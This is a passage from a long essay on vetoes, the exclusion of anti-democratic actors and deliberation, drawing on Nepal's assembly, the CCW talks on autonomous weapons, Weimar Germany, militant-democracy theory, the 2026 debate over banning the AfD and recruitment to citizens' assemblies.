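Each side accused the other of blocking, and it is unclear from the record which was right. Bhandari blames the leaders of almost all the parties. He says they struck private bargains and expected members to wait for instructions, so the assembly hardly deliberated. He also quotes the journalist Kanak Mani Dixit, who wrote that the drafting took place under Maoist threats of revolt. Bhandari is a critic of ethnic federalism, which probably influences his judgement that its supporters argued badly. Still, his account suggests that the voting rule was only part of the problem, because members who could not change their position without permission would have struggled to agree under any rule.

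A firm deadline did not prevent the assembly from failing either. Deadlines put pressure on people who dislike what will happen if there is no agreement, and the parties could accept an interim constitution and new elections.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts or bans weapons regarded as indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years. If each party were independently 99 per cent likely to accept a text, all 128 would accept it only 28 per cent of the time. At least two parties, Russia and the United States, opposed the main proposal from the start. Deadlock suits them because they face no new restrictions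 without a new agreement.

The same question has a very different outcome when states can vote on it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a non-binding resolution, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It called on the parties to the CCW to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations".

A group of government experts was doing that work under a 2023 mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2025), to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. The group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. That condition keeps other states from accepting a state's concessions without giving anything in return, but it also lets any state reopen the whole text in the final week. Roughly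 this happened, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. On 4 September 2026, the last day, most states supported the draft, but diplomats said that Russia and the United States had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, and India and Turkey also leaned that way.

That evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted a report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey had said hours earlier it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

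Some of the agreement depended on vague wording. The December draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components, while the final version describes the components as "operating together". The chair said the new phrase meant the same and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), doubts that the two phrases mean the same. A distant sensor that happens to feed data to a missile battery might count as part of the weapon under the new phrase but not the old one. Sari expects such questions to return in later negotiations.

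A week later the states met to prepare for the convention's review conference in November. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, records Russia's delegate saying he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because humanitarian law already applied. The American delegate praised the report and asked for more time, probably several years with more sessions in each. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and said another mandate merely to discuss would solve nothing.

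When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in an argument about the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Løvold had predicted this the day before and warned that it could delay the real discussion by a day or more (*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, 2026). A similar Russian objection in November 2024 forced the parties to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

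Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority backed it early in the week. By Thursday evening its main clauses were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Overnight on Friday its supporters gave up the word "protocol", then the presumption that the result would be one. At about two in the morning the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of this took place in closed meetings, but other reports agree about the result. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous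 weapons* (2026) describes a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, under which states will decide whether it is binding only after they have drafted it. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

The majority kept making concessions, and Russia could wait because its consent was needed just as much at half past three as on Monday. Delegates heard that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, the team was like the delegates from Delaware in 1787, and no argument made in the room could have moved it. That does not prove that Moscow acted in bad faith. Russia and the United States gave reasons for their view that existing law is enough. A government can sincerely hold that view while also wanting, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) puts it,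 a freer hand to develop the weapons.

The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but it changes the 2023 mandate only slightly, from drafting elements to drafting an instrument. Several governments that disagree about a treaty also defended the forum. At the September meeting, South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all the major states involved. Campaigners answer that states can write a treaty without the objectors, as they did for landmines in 1997. Most countries have joined that treaty, but Russia, the United States and China have not.

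### What vetoes protect

One argument for a veto is that it protects people who would otherwise always lose. A linguistic or religious minority with 20 per cent of the seats can argue well for decades and still lose every vote on its schools. Nepal's first assembly let objectors stop everything. Its second, elected in 2013, showed that going ahead without them can also be dangerous. It adopted a constitution in September 2015 with 507 votes out of 598, but most parties from the southern plains boycotted the vote because they objected to the provincial boundaries. Dozens of people died in protests that year, and a blockade of the border with India cut off fuel for months.

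Vetoes can also improve proposals. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) argues that as a group requires more votes for a decision, each member runs less risk of having a harmful decision imposed on them, but the group spends more time and effort reaching agreement. Only unanimity removes that risk completely, because a proposal that harms someone will fail unless its backers compensate that person. The best rule minimizes the combined total of expected harm from bad decisions and effort spent reaching agreement, so it should be stricter where a bad decision would do more damage. In Chile's constitutional convention of 2021–22, right-wing members had too few seats for a veto. With one, they might have forced a draft that more voters could accept, or they might have left the country with no draft.

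Buchanan and Tullock's guarantee covers only harm done by new decisions. Unanimity does not protect people harmed by the existing arrangement, since anyone who benefits from it can veto its repeal. John C. Calhoun, the American politician who wrote the best-known early defence of minority vetoes, wanted them largely so that the slave states could protect slavery, and enslaved people had no veto. How much a veto protects the weak therefore depends on who holds it and on what happens to everyone else when a decision is blocked.

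Some countries limit the veto to matters that a minority considers vital, and make it temporary. In Belgium, three-quarters of the French-speaking or Dutch-speaking members of either chamber of parliament can suspend a bill if they explain why they believe it would seriously damage relations between the communities. The cabinet, which has equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, then has 30 days to suggest a solution, after which parliament may vote on the bill. Members have used this "alarm bell" only twice since its creation in 1970. Other bodies still seek agreement but no longer let one participant block a decision. Examples include the "sufficient consensus" rule in peace talks and the "rough consensus" rule among internet engineers.

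## Takeover, dissolution by force and the case for exclusion

A deputy who blocks decisions still needs the assembly to exist, because his veto matters only while decisions require his consent. Other participants don't need the assembly. The Nazis entered the German Reichstag to end it from inside. The Bolsheviks took their seats in Russia's Constituent Assembly, lost a vote and had soldiers close it. These cases, especially the German one, led lawyers and philosophers to ask whether a democracy must admit people who intend to abolish it.

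### Petrograd, January 1918

For much of 1917 the Bolsheviks accused Russia's Provisional Government of delaying elections to a constituent assembly. They overthrew that government in early November, by the modern calendar, and let the voting begin on 25 November as planned. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whom most peasants supported, won 37.6 per cent of the vote and 324 of the 767 seats. The Bolsheviks won 23.3 per cent and 183 seats.

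Lenin objected that the Socialist Revolutionaries had drawn up their candidate lists before their left wing broke away and sided with the Bolsheviks, so peasants had voted for a party that no longer existed in that form. This objection was valid, and new elections could have resolved it. But he also argued that a republic of soviets (councils of workers, soldiers and peasants) was a higher form of democracy than any parliament and that the assembly had to recognize Soviet power without reservation, and no election result could have settled those claims.

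The assembly met on 18 January 1918. Earlier that day troops had fired on a march supporting it, killing at least ten people, and armed sailors and soldiers filled the galleries. Yakov Sverdlov read out a "Declaration of Rights of the Working and Exploited People" and asked the deputies to adopt it. The declaration gave all power to the soviets, endorsed the decrees the Bolshevik government had already issued, and left the assembly only the task of stating general principles for a socialist society. The deputies voted 237 to roughly 140 not to take it up.

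After a recess, the Bolsheviks announced that the assembly had a counter-revolutionary majority and that they were leaving. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries followed a few hours later. The remaining deputies hurriedly passed a land law and declared Russia a democratic federal republic. At about four in the morning, the sailor commanding the guard told the chairman, Viktor Chernov, to close the meeting because "the guard is tired". When the deputies came back later that day, they found the doors locked, and the soviets' executive committee dissolved the assembly by decree.

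Excluding the Bolsheviks probably would not have helped. They held under a quarter of the seats, too few to win a vote, and they used troops to close the assembly from outside. Like the Houthis in Sanaa, they already controlled the capital. A rule barring them from the chamber would only have led them to dissolve the assembly sooner.

### Berlin, 1932–33

In the Reichstag, by contrast, seats mattered a great deal. Joseph Goebbels wrote in his newspaper in 1928 that the Nazis were entering parliament to arm themselves from democracy's arsenal. In the July 1932 election they won 230 of 608 seats and the Communists won 89, giving the two parties 52 per cent between them. In November the Nazis fell to 196 of 584 seats and the Communists rose to 100, so together they still held just over half.

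Under the constitution of the Weimar Republic, a chancellor had to resign if a majority voted no confidence in him, even if that majority could not agree on a successor. A majority could also repeal the president's emergency decrees. The Nazis and Communists were killing each other in the streets and could never have governed together, but they could vote together to bring down any government. Most of the other parties sometimes helped. On 12 September 1932 the Reichstag passed a Communist motion against Chancellor Franz von Papen by 512 votes to 42, while Hermann Göring, in the chair, pretended not to see Papen waving an order to dissolve the house. The Reichstag sat on only 13 days that year and passed five laws. President Hindenburg governed by decree, and on 30 January 1933 he appointed Hitler chancellor in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Papen, who became vice-chancellor, expected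 to control Hitler.

An arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building on 27 February. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and police began arresting Communists by the thousand. On 5 March the Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote and 288 of 647 seats, and their nationalist allies won another 52. That was enough to govern, but Hitler wanted the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament. Because the act altered the constitution, at least two-thirds of all members had to attend and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it.

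The Reichstag passed the act on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, with storm troopers in the building. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The 109 absent members included all 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats, most of them in prison, in hiding or abroad.

The 444 votes for the act were more than two-thirds of all 647 members, so the arrests did not change the result. But they removed the Catholic Centre Party's power to stop the act. In a full chamber the government needed 432 votes, and without the Centre's 73 it would have had about 370. With 109 members missing it needed only 359, so it would have won even if the whole Centre had voted no. The opposition might have stayed away to deprive the chamber of a quorum, but the Nazis had changed the rules so that members absent without an excuse counted as present. The Centre's leaders voted yes partly out of fear and partly because Hitler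 had made them promises about the Church and the courts. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

### The argument for exclusion

Karl Loewenstein, a Munich lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, drew the first systematic lesson in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He thought fascism was a technique for winning power by stirring up emotion and had very little doctrine, so argument would not defeat it. Fascists used free speech, elections and parliamentary immunity to enter government and then abolished all three. Loewenstein therefore called for *militant democracy*, in which a democracy restricts the political rights of people who would use them to abolish it. He catalogued the laws European countries had already passed against private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties, and he wanted democracies to defend themselves "even at the risk and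 cost of violating fundamental principles". He was willing to call the result an authoritarian democracy, at least while the emergency lasted.

Karl Popper's version is much better known and more cautious. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argues that unlimited tolerance destroys itself, because the intolerant will use it to destroy the tolerant. People often quote only that sentence, but Popper goes on to say that suppressing intolerant opinions would be most unwise as long as others can counter them by argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He thinks the tolerant should claim a right to use force because the intolerant may reject all argument, forbid their followers to listen to it, and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols". His target is therefore a refuser who recruits other refusers, not someone who argues for a repellent view and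 listens to the replies.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls accepts that an intolerant sect has no standing to complain when others refuse to tolerate it, since people can fairly complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. But he holds that others may suppress the sect only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Until then, Rawls would rely on those institutions, because people who grow up with the benefits of liberty tend to become attached to it. He concedes that this will not work if the sect is strong enough to impose its will at once.

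In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls calls people unreasonable if they will not offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. He expects every free society to have doctrines that reject democratic freedoms, and he writes of "containing them" as one contains war and disease. He leaves open what a government may do to the people who hold such doctrines, a question Jonathan Quong takes up in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004). Quong argues that a law can be legitimate even though unreasonable citizens object to it, because their objections to other people's equality carry no weight. These citizens keep their ordinary rights, including the vote, a fair trial and a share of public services, but they have no right to use those freedoms for unreasonable ends. On this view, a member of a racist party may vote and worship like anyone else but cannot claim a right to run a school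 that teaches children that their neighbours are inferior. The difficulty is that whether an act such as hiring a hall is protected depends on its purpose, which some official has to judge.

Alexander Kirshner gives extremists a stronger claim than Quong does. In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), he argues that people who oppose democracy still have a legitimate interest in taking part in it, so excluding them damages democracy even when it is justified. He would permit defensive measures only against those who violate or threaten other people's ability to participate, and only as far as needed to protect that ability. Those who impose the measures should accept responsibility for the damage and let the excluded return to political life. Quong and Kirshner might well agree about a party with a private army, but they would disagree about a peaceful party that hopes one day to take the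 vote from a minority.

### Who decides who is intolerant

Weimar Germany had legal means to act against the Nazis. The authorities banned the party after its failed putsch of 1923, several states forbade Hitler to speak in public until 1927 or 1928, and the national government banned the storm troopers in April 1932. Papen lifted that ban two months later in the hope of winning Nazi support. Better laws would not have helped much while the people enforcing them were bargaining with Hitler.

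Hitler's government then used the same emergency powers against the republic. The emergency article of the constitution was meant to protect the republic, and the first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, had used it against armed revolts from both left and right. Hitler's cabinet based the decree of 28 February 1933 on this article and described the decree as a defence against Communist violence. Many Germans believed this, and the Communists had promised to overthrow the republic. A Popperian who knew only the official account might have approved of the decree.

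Thailand has a functioning Constitutional Court, whose judges recently used the language of militant democracy against people who wanted to change a law through parliament. The Move Forward party won the most seats in the 2023 election with a programme that included softening the law against insulting the monarchy. The court ruled that campaigning for this change amounted to an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order, and in August 2024 it dissolved the party and barred its leaders from politics for ten years.

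Honest judges would also make mistakes, and could ban more harmless parties than dangerous ones. Suppose that of 1,000 parties accused of extremism, 20 would abolish elections if they came to power, and that judges assess nine parties in ten correctly. They would ban 18 of the 20 dangerous parties and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Bans may still be justified, because one dictatorship may do more harm than 98 mistaken bans. But the risk of error is why it matters how easily a banned party's voters can regroup, and why many countries make bans difficult. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommended in 1999 that states ban only parties that use violence or advocate it as a means of overthrowing the democratic order. In Germany, only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, and six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree.

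### Does taking part moderate extremists?

Rawls hoped that life under free institutions would win over the intolerant. Political scientists have tested a similar idea, that parties have to soften their demands to win votes and allies. In the most famous case, Papen relied on this idea and failed, but he was offering Hitler the chancellery and the police, which left Hitler with little need for allies.

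Jillian Schwedler's *Faith in Moderation* (2006) compares two Islamist parties that had taken part in elections for years. Jordan's Islamic Action Front became more willing to accept rival views as legitimate, but Yemen's Islah on the whole did not. Schwedler attributes the difference largely to debates inside the Jordanian party about what Islam permitted. If that is right, moderation depends on members who are prepared to argue with one another, and outsiders cannot create such members by inviting a party to take part.

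Studies of Western Europe have reached different conclusions about whether exclusion keeps radical parties extreme. Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug found in 2007 that anti-immigration parties tended to moderate where other parties cooperated with them and stay extreme where other parties shunned them. Tjitske Akkerman and Matthijs Rooduijn, using a different measure of party positions in 2015, found no such pattern. Established parties may also prefer to cooperate with radical parties that are already moderating, which would produce the 2007 result even if cooperation had no effect.

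Inclusion can also change voters. Vicente Valentim (2021) compared radical-right parties that narrowly cleared the threshold for entering parliament with others that narrowly missed it. Once a party had seats, more of its voters were willing to admit in surveys that they had voted for it. Valentim concludes that representation makes such support more socially acceptable. This is a drawback of inclusion even if the party becomes milder.

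### What bans and coalition boycotts achieve

No one can run an experiment on party bans, and governments tend to ban parties that are already violent or growing. The evidence is mostly historical cases that support different conclusions.

| Party | How others treated it | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party, West Germany | Court ban in 1952 | 11% in Lower Saxony in 1951; no comparable successor for years |
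| Welfare Party and its successors, Turkey | Court bans in 1998 and 2001 | 21.4% in 1995, 15.4% in 1999, 34.3% in 2002 |
| Vlaams Blok, later Vlaams Belang, Flanders | Shut out of every regional government | 24.2% in 2004, 5.9% in 2014, 22.7% in 2024 |
| Freedom Party, Austria | Brought into national government in 2000 and 2017 | 26.9% in 1999, 10.0% in 2002, 26.0% in 2017, 16.2% in 2019, 28.8% in 2024 |

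West Germany's ban on the Socialist Reich Party, which former Nazis had founded, looks like a success, but the economy was growing quickly and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's Christian Democrats were absorbing much of the right. In Turkey, politicians from the banned Welfare and Virtue parties founded the AKP and won power within 18 months of the second ban. They had dropped much of their Islamist programme by then, so the bans arguably moderated them. But the AKP's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, later concentrated power in his own hands and had opponents jailed, so any moderating effect did not last.

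There is a better case that Spain's 2003 ban on Batasuna worked. Batasuna was the political wing of ETA, an armed Basque separatist group that killed more than 800 people. ETA ended its campaign in 2011, and a coalition that includes Batasuna's political successors won about 32 per cent of the vote in the 2024 Basque election. The police had also dismantled much of ETA, so nobody can say how much the ban contributed. But the ban targeted violence rather than the aim of independence, and the people it excluded could see that they had to break clearly with violence to return to legal politics.

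Legal action against a politician can also attract voters to their party. In January 2009, a Dutch court ordered the prosecution of the politician Geert Wilders for hate speech. Van Spanje and Claes de Vreese estimated that the decision raised support for his party by one to five percentage points among voters who moderately favoured the assimilation of minorities.

Keeping a party out of government has no consistent effect on its vote either. The Flemish figures rose and fell while the policy stayed the same. Austria's Freedom Party lost heavily each time it governed, after a split in 2002 and a corruption scandal in 2019, and then recovered. A coalition boycott does reliably deny the party ministries, including the one in charge of the police. The comparison with 1933 suggests that keeping the party out of these ministries matters more than a few points of the vote. Giovanni Capoccia reached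 a related conclusion in *Defending Democracy* (2005), a study of interwar Europe. In Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Finland, where democracy survived the challenge from domestic extremists, mainstream parties joined forces against them and combined repression with efforts to win back their supporters. A boycott is hard to sustain if the excluded party approaches half the seats, because all the other parties then have to govern together whatever their differences, and a few defectors can end the arrangement.

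### Germany in 2026

The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) came second in the federal election of February 2025. Other parties refuse to govern with it, a policy known as the firewall. In September 2026 the AfD won 43.8 per cent of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt. The new state parliament then elected Tobias Rausch as its president by 48 votes to 29, with five abstentions, making him the first AfD politician to preside over a German parliament, according to Xinhua's *Saxony-Anhalt elects first AfD state parliament president in Germany* (2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Brandmauer gefallen* (2026) reports that four of the 48 votes came from outside the AfD and the smaller populist party BSW. Kissmann (2026) wrote in *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* that in early December the AfD was three votes short of the majority it needed to make Ulrich Siegmund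 state premier.

The prospect of an AfD premier has revived a debate about banning the party. The federal government or either chamber of the federal parliament can ask the Constitutional Court for a ban. As Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains, the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, treats a party as unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it seeks to impair or abolish the free democratic order or to endanger the country's existence. The court has banned only the Socialist Reich Party and, in 1956, the Communists. In 2017 it refused to ban the neo-Nazi NPD, finding that the party's aims were unconstitutional but that it was too weak to have any prospect of achieving them.

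That ruling is close to Rawls's position, and it makes a ban hard to time. The court will not ban a party while it is small, but banning it once it is large enough removes the representatives of millions of people. In Saxony-Anhalt, a ban would remove the largest group in parliament. The remaining parties would then find agreement easier because their opponents were gone, as Egypt's Islamists did after their opponents had left.

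The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German litigation group, argued in June 2026 that the AfD meets the court's test. Eight experts spent more than 13 months examining over three million data points from public sources. GFF concluded that the party would violate the dignity of five groups, including Muslims and Germans with a migrant background, and that it has the means to carry out its aims. GFF's project leader, Bijan Moini, told DW that the AfD also opposes democracy by seeking to suppress its political opponents. No court has yet endorsed that view of the whole party. In February, a Cologne court barred the domestic intelligence agency from publicly classifying the AfD as extremist until full proceedings have ended, according to Daily Sabah's *German court bars intelligence agency from labeling AfD as extremist*.

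Opinion on a ban is divided, even among the AfD's opponents. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) describes an open letter from at least 1,051 lawyers who want proceedings to begin at once. Defence minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, want a legal review but do not expect a ban on the entire party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). In a May poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 per cent of Germans opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one. Federal and state interior ministers discussed the matter in early December but agreed on no joint steps, as Knauth's *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026) reports. Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders, expects an application for a ban in 2027, according to Märkische Oderzeitung's *„Sie werden es probieren“* (2026).

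### Excluding outcomes instead of people

A constitution can rule out certain results no matter who proposes them, whereas a ban excludes people for what they might do. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, even if the vote is unanimous. Article 67 lets the Bundestag remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. The Nazis and Communists, who together held a majority in 1932, could not have used it because they would not have agreed on a successor. In December 2024 the Bundestag wrote the structure of the Constitutional Court into the Basic Law, so that a simple majority can no longer change it.

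Under such rules, nobody has to decide who is intolerant or whether a deputy is sincere, and the same limits apply to a Christian Democrat and a member of the AfD. The deputy keeps his seat, where others can argue with him and he can defend his voters' interests on everything else. In the building with the leaking roof, the households could let the owner who holds the bank card stay in the meeting, require two signatures for every payment, and agree that no vote can abolish the meeting.

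The list of forbidden outcomes has to be short, or it will settle in advance the questions people were supposed to deliberate about. It can also protect the wrong things. Until 1808, the United States Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress prohibit the import of slaves. And a prohibition lasts only while somebody with power enforces it. Under the Enabling Act, the cabinet's laws could not affect the existence of the Reichstag or of the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, but Hitler's government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934.

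## Absent and disruptive members in citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies seldom have to decide whether to exclude people who reject deliberation, because most of those people never join. Organizers choose members by lot, so a party or movement cannot send delegates as it would to a constituent assembly, and anyone selected can decline. Researchers have therefore learned much more about people who agree to deliberate than about people who don't.

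### From the register to the room

Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for citizens' assemblies, explains that recruitment usually involves two draws by lot. People can drop out before the first draw, between the two, or after the second.

1. Organizers draw a large random sample of residents from a population register or a list of addresses or telephone numbers.
2. They invite everyone in the sample. Most people decline or never answer, and most refusers probably drop out here.
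3. From the volunteers, organizers draw a smaller group that resembles the population in age, gender, education, place of residence and sometimes migration background.
4. Some of the people chosen fail to turn up. Belgium's G1000, a one-day meeting in 2011, aimed for 1,000 participants and got 704.
5. If there are several sessions, members who have lost patience can stop coming.

The second draw can correct some of the imbalance among volunteers. When 2,004 people registered for a Swiss assembly in 2025, most were men, and the University of Zurich reports that the second draw restored the gender balance. Education is harder to balance, and organizers rarely ask whether volunteers believe in settling questions by discussion.

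Small differences in people's willingness to take part can leave an assembly with almost no members who reject deliberation. Suppose that one resident in ten rejects deliberation, and that these residents accept an invitation 0.5 per cent of the time while everyone else accepts 3.3 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 invitations, 5 people who reject deliberation and 297 others would accept. An assembly of 100 drawn at random from these volunteers would include one or two people who reject deliberation on average, compared with ten in a cross-section of residents.

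### Why people in Belgium declined

An overall acceptance rate of 3 per cent is realistic for invitations to a citizens' assembly. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) examines three Belgian cases with almost the same rate. The G1000's recruiters dialled random telephone numbers, and 3.0 per cent of the people they reached agreed to come. For the G100, a weekend meeting in the municipality of Grez-Doiceau in 2014, volunteers called 115 numbers and recruited three participants, or 2.6 per cent. The other 44 people who came had heard about it from friends, family or advertisements. The province of Luxembourg sent 2,500 letters for its Climate Citizens Parliament in 2015 and received 75 positive replies, or 3 per cent.

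None of the three paid its participants, and other mini-publics have done better. Published rates range from about 1 to 30 per cent, though organizers calculate them in very different ways.

Between November 2014 and February 2016, Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined: ten from the G1000, ten from the G100 and fourteen from the climate panel. The interviews lasted between 45 minutes and two hours and mostly took place in people's homes. Jacquet stopped when further interviews produced no new reasons for declining. Interviewees gave six reasons in all, and many gave more than one.

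Three reasons for not attending came up often. Some people wanted to keep their free time for their families or businesses. Some had a wedding or a weekend class on the same day, and a few of these admitted they were glad of the excuse. Others thought the meeting would have no effect. They saw no point in a discussion that nobody outside would hear about, though they did not demand that its decisions be binding.

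Less often, people said they knew too little about politics or disliked speaking in front of strangers. One retired man remembered an audience mocking him at a local meeting. The remaining reason was a general rejection of politics. A man of 64 described the authorities' attitude as "let's pretend to listen to the public". He was talking about the G100, which local residents had organized without help from the authorities, but people who felt this way either did not notice this or did not believe it.

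So most of the 97 per cent, such as a mother of three who keeps her weekends for her children, had not rejected the exchange of reasons. The alienated come closest to rejecting it, and the interviews probably understate how many there are, since someone who distrusts every official invitation may also turn down a researcher. The people who had declined the G1000 were also explaining their response to a telephone call from at least three years earlier, and may have misremembered their reasons.

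### Support for assemblies and willingness to attend

Pilet et al. (2020), however, surveyed people in 15 Western European countries and found that support for citizens' assemblies was higher among those who had less education, felt less competent in politics and disliked political elites. They concluded that support comes from the "enraged" more than the "engaged". But in an experiment within the survey, support rose when respondents learned that their fellow citizens shared their opinions on some issues. In the published version, Pilet et al. (2023) conclude that assemblies can win back disengaged citizens only if these citizens expect a result they like. This is a weak commitment to deliberation, because they may withdraw their support if they lose the argument.

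Supporting assemblies is also different from attending one. Rojon and Pilet (2021), in *Engaged, Indifferent, Skeptical or Critical?*, showed 1,559 people in the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom descriptions of an imaginary local mini-public. Respondents rated it from 0 to 10 as a way of making decisions, then rated their likelihood of taking part. A statistical method sorted them into four groups by their pattern of answers. The ranges below cover the four countries.

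| Group | Share of respondents | Support | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 28–42% | 7.1–7.8 | 7.7–9.1 |
| Indifferent | 41–50% | 5.0–5.5 | 4.2–5.5 |
| Sceptical (not found in the UK) | 5–12% | 1.5–2.1 | 8.0–9.3 |
| Critical | 11–18% | 1.3–3.6 | 0.7–1.3 |

The critics and the sceptics have equally low opinions of mini-publics, but only the sceptics would attend one. The sceptics tend to be well educated and interested in politics, to think fairly well of politicians, and to doubt that ordinary citizens understand much. Rojon and Pilet suggest that they would attend to keep people they see as less competent from deciding. If so, an assembly's most likely opponent among its own members is a confident, well-educated person who thinks the others shouldn't be there.

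These are stated intentions, which people overstate. About a third of respondents fell into the engaged group, roughly ten times the share of Belgians who accepted a real invitation.

Some people's hostility to deliberation depends on who organizes it. For *Picturing deliberation*, van der Does and Petit held eleven focus groups in Brussels with 54 dissatisfied people, including Yellow Vest protesters, young climate activists, homeless people and cleaners at the European Parliament. They showed each group a photograph of citizens talking around tables. Participants who took it for an informal conversation, such as neighbours sharing a meal, spoke warmly of it, while those who took it for an organized policy discussion were much more negative and associated it with "the system". In France, supporters of the Yellow Vests mostly denounced the government's Great Debate of 2019, and few attended.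 Many of them had been arguing about politics with strangers at roundabouts for months, so they were evidently willing to deliberate elsewhere.

### What quotas cannot correct

A quota for people without degrees determines how many of them attend but not which ones. Suppose half of all people without degrees follow politics, and this half accepts invitations five times as often as the other. Then five out of six volunteers without degrees will follow politics, however high the organizers set the quota. Talukder and Paulis, in *Reconsidering Diversity*, found this pattern in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Poland, where members of mini-publics were more interested in politics than the general population whatever their social background. Politically engaged people also held different views on the topics under discussion. In Rojon and Pilet's survey, education and income did little to predict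 who was a critic, whereas low political interest was a predictor in all four countries. Balancing an assembly by education would therefore bring in few additional critics.

Organizers can instead set quotas for attitudes. Sweden's national climate assembly selected members partly by the party they would vote for and how much they worried about climate change, and paid each of them 8,000 kronor (about 715 euros), according to *Climate Assembly in Sweden*. Daw's *Who's in the Room?* compared the opinions its members held before the discussions with a national survey, and did the same for an earlier Swedish panel on food that had used only geographical and demographic quotas. The food panel differed significantly from the public on 9 out of 16 questions, and the climate assembly on 3 out of 26. The quotas may not explain all of this large improvement, because the assembly also paid better.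 People with the most extreme scepticism about climate policy were still missing from both groups. A quota for people who worry little about the climate doesn't guarantee their inclusion, because people who are only mildly unconcerned can fill it.

Another method is door-knocking. In six German constituencies, a project called Hallo Bundestag visited people who had not answered its letter and encouraged them to join discussions with their member of parliament. *Participation strengthens trust in governments* reports that the visits reached people who do not vote or who feel powerless. Visits are a good way to recruit people who are discouraged, but someone who has thought about deliberation and rejected it can still refuse.

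### Disruption inside the assembly

Members who try to wreck an assembly seem to be rare. *Holding this space* (Parry, 2024) analyses interviews with 25 people who design and run mini-publics, mostly in Europe and Australia. The interviewees described two cases in which the lottery selected people with vested interests, who then tried to undermine the process. They had far more trouble with the public authorities that hired them. Some authorities tried to influence the choice of experts or rewrite the members' final report, and one threatened to withhold payment until it got its way.

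The interviewers found these practitioners through their own professional network, and people who sell deliberation have some reason to play down its failures. Still, the practitioners were frank about their clients, so they probably weren't hiding many saboteurs, though they may have missed discreet ones.

*When Deliberation Goes Wrong*, a guide for practitioners, lists eight kinds of difficult member. They include the "Dominator", who leaves others no room to speak; the "Answer-Holder", who already knows the solution; the "Caucus Leader", who recruits allies inside and outside the group; and the "Institution Attacker", who lobbies against the organization hosting the event. According to the guide, many such people do not realize the effect they have, and a good facilitator can work with nearly all of them. The group agrees on standards of behaviour at the start. If someone's conduct gets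 worse, the facilitators follow steps agreed in advance with the host and try to keep the person involved. They ask a member to leave only when others' safety or wellbeing is at risk, and they tell the rest of the group what happened.

Some of Parry's interviewees let members write their own code of ethics, choose the experts and control the final report. These interviewees have found that members quickly notice when an outsider tries to steer them, and resist and report it.

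All these measures deal with conduct. They would stop the owner in the leaking building who talks until the caretaker locks up, but not the one who praises the new roof because he plans to sell in spring, since he is polite, takes turns and gives reasons.

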